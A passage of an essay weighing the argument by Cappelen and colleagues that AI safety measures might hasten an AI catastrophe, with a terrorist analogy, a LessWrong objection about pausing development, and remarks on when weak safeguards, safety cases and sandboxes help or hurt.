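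Their own example shows why the first failure isn't all that matters. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously do it. They reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, isn't certain, and that safety measures might bring it closer, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding and become powerful sooner.

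The third premise is therefore the most important one to test, and it isn't true of every safety measure. The LessWrong post *AI safety a climb to armageddon* objects that stopping the development of more powerful AI, the main measure Yudkowsky and others call for, is nothing like giving the climber chalk. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they list a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

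The value of other safeguards depends partly on what the developer would do without them. If a company would release the same model on the same day anyway, even a weak safeguard may prevent some harm, and it does little to make AI more powerful. If the company would hold the model back without the safeguard, a weak one could be worse than none. Safety cases and sandboxes deserve especially hard testing because developers use them to decide whether to go ahead.
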